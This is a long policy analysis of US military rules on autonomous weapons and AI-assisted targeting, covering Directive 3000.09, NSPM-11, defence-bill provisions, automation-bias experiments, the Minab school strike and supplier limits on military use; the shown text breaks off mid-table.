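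This is a reasonable argument for flexibility. When missiles are twenty seconds from a ship, the ship could be sunk if a sailor has to approve each shot from its automatic gun. The same gun would need much closer control in a crowded city, and a fixed rule strict enough for the city would be too strict at sea.

But the reply doesn't explain why the department cannot list the factors that matter, such as the number of civilians nearby, the time available, and whether anyone can recall the weapon after launch. Negligence law also relies on a flexible word, "reasonable", but courts publish their decisions, so people can learn from past cases what the word requires. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the department's reviews, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether past reviews have given "appropriate"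 a more definite meaning.

The law of war applies at every level of autonomy. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The directive requires a legal review whenever the department buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. That leaves open how much they must know before ordering a strike.

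### Testing

The testing requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that its developers can quickly reprogram it with new data. The weapon's controls must make clear to trained operators what they have to do, what the weapon will do, and how to switch functions on and off.

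Even after the first round of operational tests, further changes to the weapon must go through appropriate testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. This could be demanding for a weapon that relied on a commercial language model, since suppliers replace their models every few months and each replacement can behave differently. The directive would not require this testing for a planning program built on the same model.

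The directive requires testers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to eliminate failures. According to the glossary, this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. Somebody therefore has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, but the directive gives no number or method for deciding. Some of that work falls to the office that oversees responsible AI, which had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

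### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

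Before development, the officials verify that the design would allow appropriate human judgment, keep the weapon within the time and area its users intended, and account for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that its developers have shown that operators can exercise judgment with the actual controls and training.

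The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this process. The examples below are invented.

| Weapon and use | Senior approval needed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile fired at a ship that an operator chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship, while a sailor can stop it | No | It is a supervised defence against equipment |
| The same gun, set to fire at people approaching the ship | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment as targets |
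| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed patrol boat from drones | No | It defends a deployed uncrewed vessel against equipment |
| Jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars by itself | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and its targets are equipment |
| Drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds | Yes | It is autonomous, and no exemption fits |

The exempt weapons still go through the department's ordinary approval process and must meet the same testing requirements. None of the exemptions lets a weapon select people as targets without senior approval. This is probably the directive's most important practical limit, although it is not a ban.

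An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ substantially from what the officials approved. If they approved the drone for use against tanks in open desert, the Army could not load new software and send it after trucks in a town without another review. The officials and their staffs have to decide what counts as a substantial difference, and a supplier's updated image model might or might not qualify. Combatant commanders also need approval before they modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

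The first review comes before formal development, which starts well after research and early prototypes, so engineers can build and test an autonomous weapon before any senior official has approved it. They can't send the prototype to war without approval, because the directive counts operational use of a prototype as fielding.

The deputy secretary may waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", and any of the four officials involved in the reviews can request a waiver. Breaking Defense noted that Horowitz did not mention the waiver when explaining the reviews to reporters. The directive's separate requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review still apply under a waiver. But the directive doesn't define urgency or set a time limit on waivers, so a weapon could stay in use for years without the approval of the three officials.

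### Memorandum 11 and the missing update

President Trump ordered the department to revise the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum sets policy for AI throughout the military and intelligence agencies and groups it under four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must find uses for AI, remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available without delay.
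- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products won't do.
- Assurance: AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously. This pillar also limits suppliers' power to switch systems off.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders answer for meeting these obligations.

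The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Developers of language models do this mainly through training and standing instructions. Controllability is the ability to monitor how a system runs and what it produces, and to correct it when necessary.

Neither steerability nor controllability requires a person to approve anything. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets could be steerable if it reliably pursued the objectives its developers gave it, and controllable if an operator could watch it and call it back. The operator might step in only after a first mistaken strike. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment" and mentions human oversight only in a complaint that competitors neglect it. The accountability pillar is about civil liberties and does not mention decisions to kill.

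Observers disagree about how much the memorandum changes. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says it reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as part of a move by the Trump administration towards more caution. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that it was not "a dramatic break" with Biden's policy and that it rightly stressed testing, steerability and controllability.

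The text supports all three to some extent, because it directs agencies both to move faster and to test rigorously. Which requirement takes priority will depend on more detailed documents it requires, including standard testing methods, due in early October, and a classified annex. The updated Directive 3000.09 is the most important of these documents for weapons.

The 90-day deadline for that update passed on 3 September. By early December the department had not published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the public rule. If the department has changed the directive without publishing it, the law required it to tell the defence committees. The classified annex, which outsiders can't see, could also contain instructions on weapons.

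#### Gallego's objections

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, sent Hegseth a letter objecting to a rapid rewrite on largely military grounds. Gallego argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allied governments might respond by withdrawing permission for American forces to use their bases or airspace. An enemy could deliberately cause such an incident to provoke that response. For example, it might use false signals to lure a poorly tested drone into attacking a village near an American base, in the hope that the host government would bar American forces from using the base.

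Gallego asked what would protect American troops from autonomous weapons and from targeting recommendations by AI decision-support systems, which the current directive mostly does not cover. He also asked whether the department had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing these weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. His letter set a deadline of 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego the week after he sent it.

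The objection to haste is weaker now that the department has taken twice the 90 days. The rest of the letter still applies, but it concerns changes the department might make, which nobody can judge without a text. Horowitz, who is less worried, told NOTUS that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is easier to justify for faults that endanger the weapon's own users than for faults that mainly endanger people across a border, which the military has less incentive to find.

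#### Should the update cover software?

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update should broaden the directive's scope because the important decisions in modern warfare are moving from the drone to the software that commands many drones at once. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system by whether it can select and engage targets without an operator. Software that assigns targets to a hundred drones and orders them to strike can do this, even if each drone only flies to the coordinates it receives. Bondar and Mande would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent with this ability, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one.

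Bondar and Mande's definition would remove doubt about whether separate software and missiles together form one "weapon system". They also write that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but their definition is narrower than that. If a lieutenant has to approve each strike, even after a four-second look, the software doesn't engage targets without an operator and remains outside the definition. Covering every agent whose actions can lead to a kill would include the agent that sends fuel to a tank battalion, which the three senior reviewers would then have to review.

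Bondar and Mande think the United States should experiment with autonomy now, in its own training and exercises, because Russia is already learning from autonomous drones in Ukraine. Wider coverage would fit that aim only if the department kept the full senior review for software that can order a strike and used a lighter process for the rest.

### The revised targeting doctrine

The public knows the 2026 revision of joint targeting doctrine mainly through retellings of Bloomberg's June report, which drew on internal documents. SoftwareSeni's retelling is the most alarming and describes people having a few seconds to veto a strike. Life.ru's Russian summary, *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), has a similarly alarming headline ("The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars"), but its text reports only that the doctrine foresees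 a more important role for AI in target selection. Life.ru receives funding from the Russian government, which has an interest in making American policy look reckless, so the headline adds little to the evidence.

Even if SoftwareSeni's version is accurate, the doctrine alone could not authorise such strikes, because it is advisory and the directive is binding policy. Software that attacks unless somebody vetoes it would probably count, together with its missiles, as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Unless it was defending a base, a crewed ship or deployed uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment, it would need approval from the three senior officials or a waiver. The public cannot find out whether the department has given either.

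### The defence bills

Congress could write parts of this policy into law through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Even if the wording stayed the same, a future defence secretary could no longer drop those requirements by signing a new directive.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 went furthest. According to the Arms Control Association, it largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law, and would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark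 Kelly had added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force.

NOTUS points out that the Senate draft doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. It does, however, list features a system must have to make judgment possible:

- supervision by human operators, with adequate monitoring data
- a way to intervene in or terminate the system's operation
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
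- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

This is a clear improvement on the word "appropriate" alone, because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a termination switch, though it is harder to check whether anyone had time to use it. The requirement to allow termination could also cause problems for ordinary weapons if Congress applied it literally, since a crew often can't call back a "fire and forget" missile after launch.

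Besides keeping the proposed repository of failures and near misses, the department would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS. The draft would put the director of operational test and evaluation in charge of ensuring that weapons work as expected, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Still, the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

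The House's May subcommittee draft covers decision support more explicitly than the Senate draft but leaves the department to write the policy. The Senate draft specifies more of the safeguards itself. It isn't limited to weapons either, since NOTUS describes it as forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. The best law would probably combine the House's coverage with the Senate's list of features, especially the records, which a planning program could keep easily.

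#### Nuclear weapons

In its one absolute restriction on AI in weapons, the Senate draft would bar the department from using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

The ban would allow advisory uses. A model could be used to assess whether radar tracks showed a real attack, write the list of options that the President sees, or help choose targets for nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning the use of models to help choose nuclear targets in a separate bill, but the committee did not adopt her proposal.

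An earlier framework, which accompanied President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, barred agencies from removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the President's nuclear decisions. Memorandum 11 rescinds Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The Senate's ban would be narrower than that framework, but a later president could not rescind the ban alone.

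#### Where the bills stand

The Senate committee reported its bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on both, and the House published a version as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). However, Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled everything. The text was still a draft on 9 December, when *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) described its measures to rein in Hegseth.

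The titles on procurement and research in the House version include standards for autonomous weapons used against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. None of their section headings mentions human judgment or the nuclear ban. The Senate's rules may still have survived, because rules on policy and operations usually appear in later titles. Reed co-wrote the bill behind those rules and was one of the two senators who released the negotiated text, which should have helped the rules' chances. The rules will not be binding until Congress passes the bill and the President signs it.

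### Who would authorise autonomy in a new command

In a speech on 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities", including some power to buy equipment. The Senate committee's draft had proposed a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems.

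The directive mostly separates the organisations that develop weapons from those that use them. The Army, for example, designs a drone, tests it and submits it for senior review, and a combatant command then uses it within the limits of the approval. The new command could do both jobs. Special Operations Command already develops some of its own weapons and has the same duties under the directive as the military services. Combining the roles could speed up fixes to problems found in combat. But the people who report a drone's faults would then work for the commander who wanted it in the field, which would make review by outside officials more important.

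Nothing made public so far would let the Autonomous Warfare Command approve its own autonomous weapons. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) calls for nominating a commander by 7 January 2027 and starting initial operations by 1 October. Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, and the officials planning this one are due to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

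Approval of autonomous weapons could become one of those authorities. The directive currently assigns it to the three senior officials, but the department is already under orders to rewrite the directive. A new version could let the command approve some weapons, perhaps cheap drones that are close variants of approved ones. If Congress first makes the review process law, as the Senate committee proposed, the secretary would have much less room to make that change alone.

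## Whether the person who approves is in fact deciding

Officials' assurances about AI in targeting mostly rest on a promise that a person will approve each strike. But an officer can approve a strike without having judged anything. An approval amounts to a decision only if the officer has:

- enough time to examine the evidence and follow up a doubt
- some information that does not come from the recommendation or the data behind it
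- the competence to recognise a bad recommendation
- a real option to refuse, so that saying no stops the strike and doesn't end a career.

Independent information is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a program nominates a building as a target because a database lists it as a barracks. An officer who checks the nomination against that database will find that they agree, but this doesn't show that the entry is correct.

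### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, sometimes despite contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, for example by striking a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a real launcher because the software raised no alert. In one of the paper's examples, which did not involve AI, the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 branch managers on the evidence of a faulty accounting system, although a software fault was far more likely than hundreds of separate thefts.

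The opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable. Training people to be suspicious of software can reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

Automation bias arises because checking takes effort, and when the machine is nearly always right, that effort nearly always seems wasted. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that tools that reduce mental load also encourage people to hand over their judgment. A 2016 research review cited in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes, though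 the total number of errors may still fall if the software improves by more than the reviewers decline.

### Two experiments with unidentified aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Horowitz, a former official, led the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer.

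In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as extensively tested or as still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation would be right.

People with moderate experience of AI relied on its advice most. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people in the middle and 16 percent for those at the top. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. The pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more credulous, although the experiment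 compared different people and did not train anyone.

However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice from any source. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent, counting rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for practice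 scores, AI background and other factors, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

The cadets cared little whether the advice came from a person or a machine, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Trusting such an adviser more is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, and the same might be true of a supplier's sales material.

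The study's figures for undue distrust are less convincing. They show that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust far more common than overtrust. The paper says it counts only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about 44 percent of them, or about 520 rounds. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed, which left no advice to reject.

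The overtrust result is better evidence because switching to a wrong answer is a mistake however the rounds are counted. It is an encouraging sign for military education, but it comes from volunteers who took a survey of about 12 minutes with no lives at stake. They also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of nominated targets sees the machine's answer first.

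Neither experiment used a language model. The advice was only a label, "friendly" or "enemy", without the reasons a language model would add. Those reasons might help a careful reader spot a flaw, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Crews can run either by hand, let it identify targets and recommend shots, or let it fire by itself unless someone stops it. Because the systems are similar, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use them to compare how the two services train people to use automation.

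According to Breaking Defense, Patriot batteries fired 11 times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Army guidance from the previous year had made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it and fire early.

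In some of the 2003 Patriot incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a misidentified target. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, has called an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

The crews had also prepared for different conditions from those they met. In the first 30 days they faced nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Suppose the software mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile, which is an invented rate. Although 99.9 percent accurate on friendly aircraft, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five.

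The Navy relies more on people. Several qualified sailors work to identify an aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Their training material includes a warning that the equipment may fail. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels and expected an attack, reported a descending military aircraft.

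Distrust of equipment can be dangerous if crews act on fear instead. A Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, still told sailors to assume an aircraft was hostile if time was short and it had not returned the correct identification signal.

The Patriot crews accepted a machine's error, while the *Vincennes* crew overrode a correct reading. This comparison suggests that doctrine and training affect which mistake a crew is likely to make. It doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer, since the *Vincennes* shootdown killed almost a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot shootdowns.

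Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer lost precision after running for a long time. Specialists had already written a fix but did not treat it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to leave the system on for so long. Operators could not have corrected the error by paying closer attention. Both explanations have some support in the case of the 2003 shootdowns, because the Defense Science Board faulted Patriot's displays and software as well as its operating philosophy.

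According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, so the department should certify systems before awarding contracts. "Largely fixed" overstates it, since the Army could change Patriot's default mode and retrain its crews. But such changes are hard to make during a war. The Army had already introduced measures to put people firmly in control before Patriot shot down the F-18.

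### Approval at ten times the volume

The following numbers are invented. Software nominates 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who has 15 minutes for each nomination catches 6 of the 10 errors, and a reviewer in a hurry catches 2. Neither rejects a correct nomination.

| Nominations | Wrong | Reviewer | Errors caught | Wrong strikes approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
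| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | Unhurried | 6 | 4 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 10 | Rushed | 2 | 8 | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Unhurried | 60 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Rushed | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |

Reviewing 100 nominations properly takes 25 hours. If the software produces 1,000 and the headquarters adds no reviewers, each nomination gets 90 seconds. Between the first and last rows of the table, the number of nominations rises tenfold and the number of wrong strikes rises twentyfold. The rushed reviewer rejects 20 nominations, and each of the 980 strikes that go ahead has a human approval on file. The rushed review reduces the share of strikes that are wrong only from 10 percent, the rate with no review, to 8.2 percent.

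Better software could make up for some of this. If it cut the share of wrong nominations from 10 percent to about 5, a rushed reviewer would approve wrong strikes at the same rate as the unhurried reviewer in the first row. But with ten times as many strikes, there would still be about ten times as many wrong ones. To keep the number of wrong strikes at four, only 5 nominations in 1,000 could be wrong.

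In the last row, a second rushed reviewer would raise the number of errors caught from 20 to 36 if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. But if both read the same out-of-date file, the second might catch nothing more.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. US officials have told reporters that American forces carried out the strike. The department had not released its inquiry by late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The published accounts of the cause come mostly from unnamed officials, and several are secondhand.

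The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Chennamkulath's (2026) *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that US databases still listed the site as military. Satellite pictures had for years shown walls around the school, a separate entrance and a playground. Some analysts had noticed, but their information never reached the main database used for targeting. A CNN source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* said a separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes, but this did not affect the database either. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that anyone could also have found the school online.

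A person very probably approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). His opinion fits Admiral Cooper's assurance that people always make that decision.

AI's part in the error is not established. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. The newspaper said Claude helped Maven identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cited sources who blamed people rather than AI. By September, officials familiar with the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that the causes included compressed timelines and heavy reliance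 on AI-enabled systems as well as the old intelligence. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the record, and the software may then have helped turn it into a target before anybody checked it. But "Maven recommended" could mean that an AI model ranked the site highly, or only that the platform displayed an old database entry. None of these accounts shows that a language model chose the school.

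More time for approval might not have saved the school. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless somebody compared new satellite pictures with old ones. An officer with a full hour and the same file would probably have approved it too. In the invented example, reviewers would catch almost none of these errors, whether or not they were rushed.

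The military did have time to make that comparison, though, because the building was a fixed site. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a longstanding list of potential targets in Iran. The military could have checked the fixed sites on that list in the months before the war, when nobody had to decide within 90 seconds.

### Human error and command responsibility

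Minab is also evidence that a slower, more human process would not necessarily be safe, because people let the database go out of date. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

Fear and fatigue make such assumptions harder to challenge. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Ranger platoon during a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated an approaching enemy, as did snipers and a machine-gun team, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They wounded two of their own. Ramos thinks that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that a person should still make the decision.

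If software makes fewer mistakes than tired people, then insisting on human approval can lead to more deaths. The *Vincennes* crew would have saved 290 people if it had relied on the machine. This argument is strongest for missile defence, where people have seconds to act and an operator can test the software on thousands of similar tracks. It is much weaker for a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years, because a person could check the target without losing the chance to strike.

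Another reason to have a person decide is that a program can't answer to a court or to the families of the dead for a wrongful strike. But people can fairly blame someone for the strike only if that person knew it was wrong or could have known. An officer who had 90 seconds to decide, using a file that contained false information, is responsible only in a formal sense.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The Cove traces the doctrine to customary law and to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but it applied a form of the doctrine in its trials after the Second World War.

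The doctrine is poorly suited to AI-assisted mistakes because it presupposes a subordinate who has committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. An officer who strikes a school, honestly and reasonably believing it is a barracks, has usually not committed a crime either. There may therefore be nobody to convict if everyone in the chain reasonably trusted the same false record.

But that condition is doubtful in the Minab case, because the facts were available to the organisation. Analysts had seen the playground but apparently had no power to stop the strike, and the person who did had probably not heard about it. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission has found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A serious inquiry would have to examine whoever was responsible for updating the database, setting the pace and staffing the checks, as well as the last person to approve the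 strike.

The department had been cutting those checks. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a programme launched in 2022 had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. Nobody has shown that the full team would have caught this error, but the programme was meant to do this kind of work, such as looking for schools near military sites.

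Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that commanders should remain responsible for decisions influenced by AI, and that doctrine should prevent faster decision cycles from obscuring that responsibility. This is right but incomplete. A commander who must answer for each approval should also have the power to slow the process down, because otherwise the rule will mostly serve to assign blame.

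### Making approval a better check

After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help a great deal, because software can compare satellite pictures of thousands of sites without fatigue. But the verifying software needs a source that the software that nominated the target did not use. Somebody also has to act on what it finds, because one tool had already detected the changes at Minab with no effect.

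Showing the sources behind a nomination would be an easy improvement. The screen could show the age of the database entry and the date somebody last compared it with a new picture. At Minab, the entry was reportedly well over ten years old. The person approving the nomination could check a date much more quickly than a written explanation, and would be less likely to mistake it for an argument.

The Cove's article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the data's origin, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud. Reading out the data's origin is useful, but the confidence score is less so, because a model can calculate a score of 0.94 from a false record. A better proposal is the article's script for the legal officer, who first asks whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. However, the legal officer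 in the article's scenario has only 30 seconds to advise, which is enough time to ask that question but not to order a new picture.

Software could also force a reviewer to consider alternatives. Before showing the approval button, it could present the best case that the "barracks" is a school or a clinic, and the evidence that would distinguish them. It could instead hide the machine's label until the reviewer had recorded their own, as both aircraft experiments did. Either check would take time, and a reviewer who had to read forty weak counterarguments a day would soon stop reading them. A staff might therefore require these checks only for targets near civilians or for records older than a set age.

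A headquarters also needs to find out whether its reviewers are catching errors. In a sampling audit, a separate team re-examines a random sample of approved targets without hurry, using fresh sources. In the last row of the invented example, a sample of 50 would contain about four wrong targets. An auditor who caught six errors in ten would find two or three of them in about 12 hours of work, enough to show that something was badly wrong. An audit done before the strikes could also stop those aimed at the wrong targets it found.

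Lewis considers checking afterwards more important than whether a human or a machine decides, because without it a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The response to Minab was slow. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit, according to the Associated Press (2026), but had published no findings more than 120 days later. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the department also delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

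The bluntest remedy is for a headquarters to cap how many targets each reviewer approves in an hour, with an exemption for defence against incoming missiles. To strike more targets, it would then have to add reviewers, who would still catch errors at the unhurried rate. Commanders would rightly object that surprise on the first day of a war depends on hitting many sites at once, but they can review fixed sites before the war and save the hurried reviews for targets that move. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, which suggests that speed later in the campaign was worth less than the daily totals implied.

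In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson objects that the department has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. An automatic halt to all strikes would be dangerous, since an enemy could trigger one by placing civilians beside a target. A narrower rule could suspend strikes on sites whose records were as old as the struck site's and came from the same source, until someone had compared each record with a current picture of the site. After the Minab strike, this would have let most of the campaign continue while analysts looked for other schools still listed as military sites.

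## Whether suppliers may limit military use

Human approval is a check inside the department, but a company that supplies a model can also try to limit how the military uses it. Anthropic did this, and in early 2026 the department responded with what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

### Where a limit can sit

A supplier can limit military use through the contract, its usage policy or the model itself. The contract may be with the department or with another contractor, such as Palantir, that builds the model into its own software. A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with the product, and it binds them because they agree to it. The developer can place a limit in the model by training it to refuse certain requests.

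The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how these limits work on military networks. In it, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. The order describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users.

| Limit | What it can do on a classified network | What it cannot do |
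| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | Give the supplier grounds to sue, or to withhold the next model | Stop a forbidden use, or reveal it |
| Usage policy | Tell users in advance what they have agreed not to do | Stop a forbidden use, or reveal it |
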